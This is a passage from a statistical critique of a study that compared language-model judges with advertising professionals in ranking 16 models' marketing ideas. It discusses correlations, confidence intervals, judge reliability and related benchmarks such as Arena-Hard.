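| Wild Ideas | Surprising Ideas | 0.597 | 0.409 | 0.265 |
| Wild Ideas | EQ Benchmark | 0.629 | 0.565 | 0.300 |

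All 27 rank correlations are positive, with a mean of 0.34. If the models' strengths are roughly normally distributed, a rho of 0.34 means that the judge orders about 61% of model pairs the same way as the professionals. The highest value, 0.629, corresponds to about 72%, and the lowest, 0.041, to about 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 27 values are not independent, because they all come from the same 16 models and the same human votes.

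The correlations varied widely by judge, averaging 0.43 for Claude, 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Gemini. The kind of brief mattered about as much, with averages of 0.46 for Wild Ideas, 0.33 for Ideas and 0.24 for Insights. This may be because the models' answers were easier to tell apart on Wild Ideas, where their embeddings were further apart than on Ideas. An Insight of fewer than ten words also gives a judge little text to assess.

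The instructions mattered less on average, with mean correlations of 0.37 for EQ Benchmark, 0.35 for Creative Strategist and 0.31 for Surprising Ideas. EQ Benchmark's top position is odd, because a one-sentence campaign idea usually has no plot or characters to assess. Surprising Ideas focuses most narrowly on originality, so its low average fits the scoring test's finding that originality is at best loosely related to what the professionals chose. But these differences are small, and individual cases vary much more. On Insights, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.168 under the Creative Strategist instructions and 0.521 under EQ Benchmark.

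The Claude judge may have led because it was the best judge of marketing ideas, or because it favoured answers by related models. The professionals ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first on Wild Ideas, the brief where the Claude judge did best, so a bias towards Claude models would have raised the correlation there. The study doesn't test for this bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could have had a similar bias, since both were among the 16 models and so judged their own answers.

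On Wild Ideas, Claude's rho is 0.597 and GPT-4o's is 0.409 under both the Creative Strategist and Surprising Ideas instructions, while Gemini's changes from 0.338 to 0.265. Both sets of instructions reward surprise, so Claude and GPT-4o may each have ranked the models the same way under both. Different rankings can also produce the same rho by coincidence, or someone may have copied the numbers into the wrong table. Leaving out one copy of each repeated value lowers the mean only from 0.34 to 0.33.

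### Whether the judges were overconfident

Bhat and colleagues conclude in their paper that model judges "often express unwarranted confidence", and on the benchmark's website they describe the judges as "5–10× more confident than humans". The judges had no way to state their confidence, so "confident" presumably refers to the spread of the Bradley-Terry scores calculated from their votes. The professionals' scores have a range of 0.45. A range five to ten times as wide would mean that a judge's top model beats its bottom model in 90% to 99% of votes, compared with 61% for the professionals.

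But a judge can produce widely spread scores without being overconfident. Suppose 61 out of 100 professionals prefer A to B. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will pick A all 100 times. The professionals' scores are close together partly because 678 people have different tastes, while a single judge applies much the same criteria to every pair. The wide spread would be a problem for someone using the judge to predict the size of a model's advantage, but it doesn't affect Spearman's rho, which depends only on the order of the models.

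### Why the scoring test can't show that the judge was wrong

The low correlations in the scoring test have at least three possible causes, because the test changes three things at once:

| | Professionals' ranking | GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One-sentence marketing ideas for a brand | Lists of uses, strange premises, stories and practical solutions |
| Quality measured | Which answer the voter would choose | Originality, flexibility or elaboration |
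| Evaluator | Advertising professionals | A language model |

Any one of three things could produce a low correlation on its own. A model that is good at inventing uses for an inner tube may be poor at advertising. Professionals may care more about whether an idea suits the brand than about how original it is. Or GPT-4o may be bad at recognising originality.

Separating the two explanations would have required human ratings of the creativity-test answers, which nobody collected. If professionals had scored those answers for originality and their scores had matched GPT-4o's but not the marketing votes, the judge would have been fine, and the problem would have been that originality on those tasks doesn't predict success in marketing. If their scores had matched the marketing votes but not GPT-4o's scores, the judge would have been at fault. GPT-4o could also have scored the marketing ideas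 themselves from 1 to 5 for originality. That would have kept the task the same and shown whether judge-scored originality predicts preference within marketing.

*Building Japanese Creativity Benchmarks and Applying them to Enhance LLM Creativity* (Fukuda, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing human ratings, though for different answers. Tests of this kind go back to *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who wrote 700 questions modelled on the Torrance tests and had GPT-4 score the answers on the four dimensions. Fukuda, Ogawa and colleagues made a Japanese version with GPT-4o as the judge, and Bhat and colleagues used the English translation of its rubric. Three university students also discussed 105 of the answers, 15 from each of seven tasks, and agreed on a score for each. GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson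 correlation with the students' scores of 0.53 for originality, 0.58 for flexibility and 0.55 for elaboration.

Two of the Japanese tasks ask about hypothetical situations, much like Task II in the marketing study. On those two tasks, GPT-4o's originality scores had correlations of 0.70 and 0.73 with the students', the highest of the seven tasks. Yet Task II had the lowest originality correlation of the four tasks in the marketing study, at 0.125. This suggests that GPT-4o may have judged the Task II answers much as people would, and that originality on such prompts has little to do with writing good marketing ideas.

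For originality in stories, however, the correlation between GPT-4o and the students was −0.21, so the judge may have been part of the problem on Task III. Neither this inference nor the previous one is strong, because each task had only 15 answers, written in Japanese and rated by students. Fukuda and colleagues also compared scores for individual answers, whereas Bhat and colleagues compared rankings of whole models.

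An agency choosing a model from a leaderboard of judge-scored creativity needs to know only whether the leaderboard predicts what its staff will prefer. The scoring test measures this directly, and for these 16 models the leaderboard predicts very little, whatever the cause of the low correlations. The cause matters to someone who wants to improve the leaderboard, because replacing GPT-4o with a better judge won't help if the tasks are the problem.

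### What the voting test holds constant

The voting test removes most of this ambiguity. The judges and the professionals evaluated the same answers to the same briefs, so neither differences between creativity tests and marketing nor luck in the models' output can explain their disagreement. If a model happened to write a weak idea for Nike, both groups saw it, whereas in the scoring test a model could be lucky in one set of answers and unlucky in the other. Later benchmarks use the same approach. *DSArena* (2026), which evaluates models on data analysis, has three judges vote on 500 pairs that people have also voted on, then compares the rankings.

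The judges were given criteria that may not describe what professionals look for, while the professionals were given none. None of the three prompts had the judge simply choose the answer an advertising professional would pick, so a better prompt might have raised the correlations. But criteria as different as surprise and plot coherence led to similar average agreement, so rewording alone probably wouldn't have closed most of the gap.

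GPT-4o took part in both tests, so we can roughly compare them. Its nine correlations in the voting test average 0.38. Its seven in the scoring test average 0.11, or 0.24 for originality alone. GPT-4o thus agreed with the professionals more when it voted on their own pairs than when it scored answers to other tasks. We would expect this if the change of task and quality lowered the correlations in addition to any fault in the judge. But with 16 models, differences of this size could also be due to chance.

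### The authors' conclusions and how others reported them

Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges "must not substitute for expert review" and should not select or rank models. The voting test supports this, but it covers only three judges from 2024 and 2025, very short marketing ideas, and the task of reproducing the full ranking of 16 closely matched models. The scoring test supports their separate conclusion that conventional creativity tests carry over poorly to marketing, but it adds almost nothing to the case against model judges because no expert rated the answers that GPT-4o scored.

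Elsewhere, the paper allows that a judge may serve as a "coarse filter", and the results fit this view better than they fit rejecting judges entirely. Judges and professionals both usually placed GPT-3.5 Turbo near the bottom, so a judge could have eliminated the weakest model, even though it couldn't reliably rank the others.

Accounts for a general audience left out these qualifications. The Springboards press release describes a check of whether AI judges agreed with human experts and reports, "They didn't." Mumbrella's *Missing spark*, an article in the Australian marketing press, advises readers not to "place any value on the AI's opinion". If the judges' opinions had no value, their correlations would scatter around zero. All 27 are positive, and several are around 0.6.

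Springboards has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Bingemann and Browne are two of its founders, and the paper recommends using language models to produce varied ideas and people to choose between them, which is close to what the company sells. In April 2026, the company launched Flint, its own language model, trained to give more varied answers (Springboards, 2026). This interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's advice and the press release, but less of a reason to doubt the correlations. The paper includes the prompts, the judges' instructions and the mean scores on the creativity tests, and it could just as easily have presented many of the correlations as moderate agreement.

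For people who use model judges anyway, Bhat and colleagues recommend combining several judges from different companies by median rank or majority vote. They didn't test whether a combined ranking would come closer to the professionals' ranking. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects human preferences on a related task, advertising inside chatbot answers. Verdicts could favor either answer or be a tie, and a majority vote of eight model judges matched the human verdict only about half the time. One small model trained on human preferences did better than the eight judges combined. Combining judges cancels out their independent errors but not their shared ones. In the marketing study, all three judges often placed o3 near the top, so their combined ranking would probably have done the same.

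## What a low or non-significant correlation shows when few models are ranked

Bhat and colleagues report that the highest correlation in their scoring test, 0.328, was not significant, and conclude that performance on standard creativity tests "does not align with human preferences" in marketing. Sixteen models are too few for such a firm conclusion. The seven correlations rule out close agreement between GPT-4o's scores and the professionals' ranking, but the true relationship could still be anywhere from partly reversed to fairly strong.

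### Significance with 16 models

A p-value is the probability that two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least as far from 0 as the observed one. Researchers usually call a correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For Spearman's rho, a common approximation converts the correlation into a t statistic:

t = rho × √((n − 2) / (1 − rho²))

With a rho of 0.328 and 16 models, t is 1.30 and the p-value is about 0.21. Two unrelated rankings of 16 models would correlate this strongly about one time in five. A correlation across 16 models must be at least about 0.50 to be significant, and none of the seven is close to that.

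A correlation between two rankings can be non-significant because the rankings are unrelated or because there are too few models to detect a relationship, and the p-value alone isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, six heads in ten coin tosses isn't good evidence that the coin is biased, but it doesn't show that the coin is fair either.

### Which correlations remain plausible

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method is the Fisher transformation, which converts rho to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

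z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

For Spearman's rho, the standard error of z is about √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3)). *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) takes this formula from Bonett and Wright. For a rho of 0.328, z is 0.341 and its standard error is 0.285. The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is −0.22 to 0.90, which converts back to correlations of −0.21 to 0.72. The table gives intervals calculated this way for all seven correlations.

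| Task and dimension | rho | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Originality | 0.328 | 0.21 | −0.21 to 0.72 |
| IV: Originality | 0.323 | 0.22 | −0.22 to 0.71 |
| III: Originality | 0.199 | 0.46 | −0.33 to 0.64 |
| II: Originality | 0.125 | 0.64 | −0.40 to 0.59 |
| II: Elaboration | 0.002 | 0.99 | −0.49 to 0.50 |
| II: Flexibility | −0.077 | 0.78 | −0.55 to 0.44 |
| III: Elaboration | −0.099 | 0.72 | −0.57 to 0.42 |

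Even the correlation of 0.002 is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction, so it is not clear evidence of no relationship. The correlation of 0.328 fits a true correlation of 0.59 about as well as it fits a true correlation of 0, because it is halfway between the two on the Fisher scale.

The intervals are equally wide for high correlations. The highest correlation in the voting test, 0.629, is significant (p ≈ 0.009), but its interval runs from 0.14 to 0.87. So the Claude judge may have reproduced the professionals' ranking of Wild Ideas very well or only slightly better than chance.

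Correlation estimates close to 1 are much more precise. *FindLink* (2026), a study of systems that assess scientific connections, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.958 between human and judge scores across only 12 systems, with an interval of 0.854 to 0.989. A small set of models can therefore confirm that a judge is excellent, but it can't easily distinguish a mediocre judge from a useless one.

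The Fisher method assumes normally distributed scores, which benchmark scores often aren't. Deutsch and colleagues tested it on automatic metrics for text summaries. They repeatedly split the systems and documents in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. It did so 87% of the time on a dataset with 16 systems, 85% with 25 systems and 72% with 58 systems. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time, because that half is also a small sample. Only the 72% result was below that, which suggests that the intervals can be too narrow.

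Deutsch and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a random sample of systems and documents, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. This also produces wide intervals. For 16 summarization systems, the interval for Kendall's tau between human ratings and ROUGE-2, a metric that counts shared two-word sequences, ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

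All these intervals treat the models as a sample from a larger group. For someone interested only in these 16 models, the uncertainty is smaller because it comes just from noise in the votes and scores. But most readers of a benchmark want to know whether the judge will also work for models released next year. The intervals are only a rough guide to that, because Bhat and colleagues chose their models with industry bodies to reflect what people were using, not at random. Adding prompts wouldn't narrow the intervals much if marketing resembles summarization, where Deutsch and colleagues found that more of the variation came from the choice of systems than from the choice of documents.

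### How many models a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant correlation when a true correlation of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 16 models, power reaches 80% only if the true correlation is about 0.65, and it is about 50% if the true correlation is 0.50. The table shows the power for different numbers of models at a correlation of 0.33.

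| Models | Smallest significant rho | 95% interval around an observed 0.33 | Power if the true rho is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.40 to 0.80 | 15% |
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.21 to 0.72 | 24% |
| 30 | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.62 | 43% |
| 70 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.53 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 92% |

If the true correlation were 0.33, about three out of four studies with 16 models would find no significant correlation. The rest would overestimate it, since only an observed correlation of 0.50 or more is significant with that many models.

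In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks with each other. When they used only a few models, Kendall's tau depended heavily on which models they chose, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, for example, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend using at least 10 randomly chosen models, preferably more. Ten models may be enough to confirm that two benchmarks agree closely, but a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.33 about 85% of the time.

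More models also require more human votes. In the marketing study, each model appeared in about 1,376 pairs. Giving 70 models as many appearances would take about 48,000 votes instead of 11,012. Spreading the original votes over 70 models would leave each with about 315 appearances and double the standard error of its score. The noisier human ranking would then offset some of the benefit of the extra models.

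### How to show that a judge does not track preferences

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a relationship is absent or negligible. They choose the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, say 0.3, and then test whether the true correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval falls within those limits.

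No result from 16 models could pass this test, because even an observed correlation of exactly 0 would have a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.43. With 32 models, an observed correlation of 0 would pass, but a study would need about 93 models to have an 80% chance of passing when the true correlation is 0. If "does not align" means that the correlation is negligible, the scoring test hasn't shown that.

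A weaker claim is that the judge's scores don't track preferences closely enough to replace human votes. Testing this claim requires only the upper end of each interval. Suppose an agency would accept a leaderboard only if its correlation with the professionals' ranking were at least 0.8. All seven intervals in the scoring test end at 0.72 or below, so the leaderboard doesn't meet that standard. In the voting test, the interval ends below 0.8 for 21 of the 27 correlations. The results therefore support Bhat and colleagues' warning against replacing experts with these judges better than they support the claim that there is no relationship. However, noise in the human ranking complicates the comparison with any fixed standard.

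### Why 27 correlations are not 27 pieces of evidence

The seven low correlations all compare GPT-4o's scores with the same human ranking of the same 16 models, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent correlations would be. If DeepSeek Chat came first in that ranking partly by luck, that luck affects all seven. The scores also overlap, because a model that writes original stories often writes original solutions too. Averaging the correlations reduces some of the noise from the judge's scores but none from the human ranking, and the sample is still only 16 models.

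The same dependence makes the 27 correlations in the voting test hard to interpret. Five of them exceed 0.50 and would each be significant if tested alone. But 27 independent tests of unrelated rankings would produce at least one significant result about 75% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 27 tests, a correlation would have to reach about 0.72 to be significant, and none of them does.

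The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because the tests overlap so much. With access to the individual rankings, researchers could instead shuffle the models' names in the human rankings many times, using the same shuffle for all three briefs, and recalculate all 27 correlations each time. The observed average of 0.34 would be convincing if few shuffles produced an average as high. This method preserves the overlap between the judges and between the briefs, so it doesn't treat the 27 correlations as independent evidence.

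It is even harder to show that one judge is better than another. The Claude judge's average correlation was 0.43 and Gemini's was 0.23, but both come from the same models and the same human votes. Machine translation researchers often compare such correlations with Williams' test. Deutsch and colleagues tried it on the summarization metric ROUGE-1 and a version that read only a random part of each summary. The full metric is probably better, but the test almost never detected this. They also applied it to 231 comparisons between translation metrics, whose correlations with human ratings averaged 0.9. Of the differences, 81 were significant, but only 3 remained so when they lowered the average correlation to 0.6. Most correlations in the marketing study are lower still, so Claude's lead over the other judges may not be real.

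Small samples also make it hard to identify the kind of mistakes a judge makes. With nine systems, Han and Kim could not tell from the rank correlations alone whether their judges' disagreements with people were random or systematic.

### What a correlation means for pairs of models

A rho of 0.33 is easier to interpret as a share of model pairs ordered alike. If the underlying scores are roughly normally distributed, the first step is to convert rho to Kendall's tau:

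tau = (2/π) × arcsin(2 × sin(π × rho / 6))

The share of pairs ordered alike is then (1 + tau)/2, as before.

| Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 86% |

A judge with a rho of 0.33 ranks 61 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order as people do, 11 more than expected by chance. The confidence interval for the Task I correlation of 0.328 corresponds to agreement on about 43% to 76% of pairs. At the low end, a developer would more often pick the model people prefer by choosing the one with the lower score.

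Treating pairs of models as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and a rho of 0.33 means about 73 of them are in the same order in both rankings. If the pairs were independent, 73 matches would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. But each model appears in 15 pairs, so if people rank one model too high, many of its pairs change together. For two unrelated rankings of 16 models, the number of matching pairs has a standard deviation of about 11, twice what it would be if the pairs were independent. Seventy-three is therefore only slightly more than one standard deviation above the 60 expected by chance.

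### Noise in the human ranking

A judge can have a low correlation with a human ranking because the ranking itself is unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. Noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed rho ≈ true rho × √(reliability of human ranking × reliability of judge's ranking)

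The formula is exact for ordinary correlations with independent errors and approximate for ranks. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.4. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on data tables, describes a similar effect, where the rankings from two benchmarks built from different samples of datasets differ more from each other than either differs from the ranking that an unlimited number of datasets would give.

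Bhat and colleagues don't report the reliability of the professionals' ranking, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of votes. When win rates are close to 50%, the Bradley-Terry score of a model with 1,376 appearances has a standard error of about 1/√(1,376 × 0.25), or 0.054, where 0.25 is the variance of a single evenly matched vote.

Chance alone would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.19 between the highest and lowest scores of 16 equally good models, because the extremes of 16 random draws from a normal distribution are 3.53 standard deviations apart on average. The actual gap was 0.45, so the ranking clearly contains real differences. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap of 0.45 implies a standard deviation of about 0.127 and a reliability of about 0.82 (1 − 0.054²/0.127²). GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score widens the gap, so the ranking of the other 15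 models is probably less reliable.

The judge's scores in the scoring test were also fairly reliable. On Task I, GPT-4o's mean originality scores have a standard deviation of 0.37 across models and a typical standard error of 0.09, which implies a reliability of about 0.94. Correcting the correlation of 0.328 for both sources of noise raises it only to about 0.37, so noise explains little of why the correlation on Task I is low. The correlation is still imprecise because few models were ranked, and the correction widens its confidence interval.

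The voting test, by contrast, used a separate human ranking for each kind of brief. If each kind received a third of the votes, the standard error rises to about 0.093, and chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of 16 equal models by about 0.33. Bhat and colleagues write that the actual gap within each kind of brief "rarely exceeds 0.3". Taken literally, chance could account for the entire spread, and the reliability of these rankings could be close to 0.

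But the 0.3 figure is hard to reconcile with the overall gap of 0.45. If votes are evenly distributed, a model's overall score is roughly the average of its scores on the three briefs, so DeepSeek Chat's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo must also average about 0.45 across the briefs. The 0.3 may describe the models without GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the software may have pulled scores based on fewer votes towards 0. If the typical gap by brief is 0.45, the reliability of each ranking is a little under 0.5.

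If the reliability of the ranking from the voting test is 0.47, a judge that ranked the models exactly by the professionals' true preferences would have an expected correlation with it of only √0.47, or about 0.68. The highest observed correlation, 0.629, would be close to that value, and the average of 0.34 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5. The judges may therefore be considerably better than their observed correlations suggest, and missing a standard of 0.8 would not be a fair reason to reject them, because even a perfect judge would usually miss it.

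These estimates assume that the briefs received equal numbers of votes, that the models appeared equally often, and that every recorded vote had a winner. Bhat and colleagues don't say how many votes were draws. If a fifth were, the standard errors would be about 12% larger. Fitting all 16 scores together, however, gives standard errors about 3% smaller than the simple formula.

The judges' votes provide some evidence that the professionals' rankings by brief aren't pure noise. If they were, their correlations with the judges' rankings would average about 0. The professionals voted separately on each kind of brief, so the noise in the three rankings would be independent, and the average of all 27 correlations would have a standard deviation of at most 0.15. The observed average is 0.34, or 2.3 times that, and an average that far from 0 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The judges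 and the professionals probably responded to some of the same qualities. But they read the same answers, so part of their agreement could come from some models happening to answer well, and might disappear if the models answered the briefs again.

Noisy human rankings are common in other fields too. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) repeatedly drew two random sets of documents and compared the human rankings of systems that resulted. With 100 documents in each set, the two rankings had a tau of at most 0.80 to 0.85. The rankings by automatic metrics became almost constant when the metrics scored the full test set of more than 11,000 documents, which also narrowed the intervals for the correlations by an average of 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other. A benchmark maker can likewise reduce a judge's noise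 cheaply by having it score more outputs, but reducing the noise in human rankings requires more votes or more consistent voters.

### Ties

Ties limit how closely two rankings can agree. On Task I, the Claude judge gave seven of the 16 models the same originality score. Those seven models form 21 pairs that Claude doesn't order at all. A version of Kendall's tau called tau-b adjusts for this:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

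P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, T is the number tied only in the first ranking, and U is the number tied only in the second. If Claude tied only the seven models and agreed with people on all 99 remaining pairs, tau-b would be 99/√(120 × 99), or 0.91. Ties like these keep a judge's tau-b below 1 even if it never puts a pair in the wrong order.

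Some researchers break ties at random instead. *Street-Level AI* (2025), which compares language models' rankings of people with official ones, did this ten times. Its datasets had between 325 and 698 cases, and every correlation between the tie-broken rankings and the original scores was above 0.98. Breaking ties can matter much more with only 16 models. If people placed the seven tied models 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on to 14th, breaking the ties in the people's order would raise rho by about 0.16, and breaking them in the opposite order would lower it by the same amount. That range is as large as the difference between most of the seven correlations in the scoring test.

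### Outliers

One or two very weak models can make a judge look better than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed this for machine translation metrics. Across 22 English–German systems, one metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but the correlation fell to −0.01 when two outliers were removed. The high correlation came mostly from the gap between those two very weak systems and the rest.

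Spearman's rho limits this effect because a terrible model can only be one place below the next worst, but with few models, one place still matters. If two rankings of 15 models are unrelated and a 16th model comes last in both, rho rises from 0 to 3/17, or about 0.18. If two models hold the last two places in both rankings and the rankings of the other 14 are unrelated, rho is about 0.33, as high as the highest correlation in the scoring test. GPT-3.5 Turbo has this effect in the marketing study.

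Removing an outlier can hide a serious error, as it would have in some of Mathur and colleagues' cases, where a metric scored a bad system too highly. They suggest identifying outliers from the human scores alone, so that the metric's mistakes don't affect which systems are excluded. Including a bad model is also useful for checking that a judge ranks it low, but someone choosing between current models also needs the correlation without GPT-3.5 Turbo.

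### Closely matched models

Similar models are harder to put in order, so a judge's correlation depends on which models a study includes. Deutsch and colleagues showed this in 2022 using BERTScore, a metric that compares the meaning of words in a summary with those in a human-written one. Across all pairs of 16 systems, BERTScore's tau with human ratings was 0.77, but for the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores, it was 0.42. For pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than half a point, a typical improvement in published papers, ROUGE-1's tau was 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another.

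Perlitz and colleagues found the same tendency in language-model benchmarks. Two benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models chosen at random, and the difference grew as the number of models shrank. This is partly because random noise can easily reverse the order of models that are close together. Deutsch and colleagues caution that there may not be enough human ratings to tell very similar systems apart, in which case a low tau could reflect noise in the ratings rather than a bad metric.

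Small groups of similar models can produce opposite correlations. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation between BLEU and human ratings for four German–English translation systems at a time. It was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. The two groups share three of their four systems, so the correlation was too unstable to show whether BLEU is a good metric.

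A rank correlation depends on how far apart the models are compared with the noise. Heineman and colleagues tested how well the ranking of small models on a benchmark predicted the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data. The ratio of the spread of the scores to the noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well this worked, though neither spread nor noise predicted it well alone. The marketing study's models are close together and its rankings by brief are noisy, so we should expect lower correlations than in a study with the same judges and a wider range of models.

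Fixed labels for correlations ignore these differences. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark's average tau with similar benchmarks low if below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7, and high above 0.7. They used 11 models, and for a single comparison between that many, an observed tau of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.72, which includes parts of all three categories. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark's correlation with those that other benchmarks achieve against the same reference. For creativity judges, the best comparison would be a second group of professionals ranking the same 16 models. If their ranking also had a correlation of about 0.34 with the first group's, the judges would agree with the first group as well as other professionals do.

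## How well judges reproduce human rankings of models on other tasks

No second ranking by advertising professionals is available, so the best comparison is with other tasks, where judges have often matched human rankings much more closely. In 2024, several benchmarks of general chat ability reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 with Chatbot Arena. But the models they compared differed far more in ability than the 16 in the marketing study, and few of their prompts called for creativity. There is less evidence on creative writing, and it is less favourable to judges.

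### High correlations with Chatbot Arena in 2024

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead of people to write the prompts and vote. One model writes questions. Two others answer them and criticize each other's answers over three rounds, and a committee of five judge models reads the debate, discusses it and votes on the winner. The resulting ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, and the correlation was still 0.92 after six newer models were added.

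Other benchmarks with a model judge also ranked the nine models much as people did, with correlations of 0.86 for Arena-Hard, 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.82 for a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. Correlations were much lower for tests with an answer key, at 0.56 for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A judge's scores for open-ended answers apparently predicted people's preferences among chatbots better than the number of correct answers did.

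Auto-Arena's lead over Arena-Hard is less secure. The 95% interval for a rho of 0.92 with nine models runs from 0.55 to 0.99, using Bonett and Wright's standard error as in the intervals for the marketing study. The two correlations may also cover different sets of models. Nine models without ties can't produce Arena-Hard's exact rho of 0.8571, but eight can. One of the nine, DeepSeek LLM 67B, is missing from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) by LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena and built Arena-Hard.

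The same leaderboard shows roughly how far apart the other eight models were. It lists each model's win rate against an early version of GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo itself won 82.6% and Llama 2 70B won 11.6%, which under Bradley-Terry implies that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Llama 2 70B about 97% of the time. The equivalent figure for the professionals' first and last choices in the marketing study was 61%.

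With a spread like this, a judge can misorder models with similar win rates and still have a high correlation. Three of the eight models had win rates between 23.1% and 23.4%. Reversing those three and ranking the rest correctly would give a rho of 0.90. In the marketing study, almost every neighbouring pair was as hard to separate as these three.

Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks almost never agree about the top three models, even when they agree well across a wide range of models. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object that researchers test judges under conditions unlike those in which developers use them, and recommend testing judges on pairs of systems closer in capability. A judge's ability to tell GPT-4 from Llama 2 is little help to someone who wants to know whether the latest version of a model is better than the previous one.

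### Why Arena-Hard's developers distrusted Spearman's rho

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, which its developers selected from 200,000 that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, once in each order, and rates one as slightly better or much better, or the two as about the same. On 20 leading models, Spearman's rho between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's was 0.94. LMSYS nevertheless called this measure potentially unreliable, because it ignores the uncertainty in each model's rank and doesn't penalize errors among the top models enough.

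As an alternative, LMSYS looked only at pairs of models that Chatbot Arena could separate with 95% confidence. For each pair, a benchmark gets 1 point if it confidently ranks the models in the same order, −1 if it confidently reverses them, and 0 if it can't separate them. Its agreement score is the average. Three benchmarks with almost the same rho have very different agreement scores.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Agreement score | Share of all pairs separated |
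|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.94 | 89% | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.91 | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | 0.91 | 26% | 23% |

MT-Bench's agreement score was low because it confidently separated few pairs of models, not because it ranked them wrongly. It separated 22.6% of pairs, while Chatbot Arena separated 85.8%. Even if all of MT-Bench's confident orderings had been right, its score could not have exceeded 0.226/0.858, or about 26%, and its actual score was almost exactly that. The judge's order was good, but with only 160 prompts per model, most of the differences were too small to be sure of.

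LMSYS also measured how well each benchmark predicts which of two models is better. For every pair of models, the benchmark's scores and their uncertainty give a probability that one is better, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth according to Chatbot Arena. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Arena-Hard got 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench now comes out ahead of AlpacaEval, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors more than uncertain predictions. A random sample of 20,000 human votes got 0.08, so Arena-Hard's judge predicted the full human ranking about as well as a fairly large new round of voting would have.

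This success depended on the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, rho fell from 0.94 to 0.77 and the agreement score from 89% to 67%. The win rates of three Claude models rose by 11 to 17 percentage points. This suggests that Claude favoured its own family, although some unrelated open models gained just as much. LMSYS noted that the GPT-4 judge may likewise have favoured GPT-4 models. If so, some of its high correlation could be luck, since voters also ranked those models near the top.

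Arena-Hard is also a poor guide to creative tasks. LMSYS chose its prompts by seven criteria, including creativity, but describes the result as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving. Answers to such prompts can contain errors that a judge and a person will both notice, but no similar errors separate a good slogan from a bad one. LMSYS found that GPT-4 Turbo penalised small errors more readily than Claude did, especially in coding and mathematics, where a small error can ruin the answer.

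### Ranking 63 systems with 48 judges

*JuStRank*, which covers more systems than the other studies, tests how much the results depend on the choice of judge. Gera and colleagues had ten language models score the Arena-Hard answers in four ways: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal grade from "very bad" to "very good", the probability that the judge says "yes" when asked if the answer is good, and a comparison with the early GPT-4's answer. They also used eight reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and output a single score.

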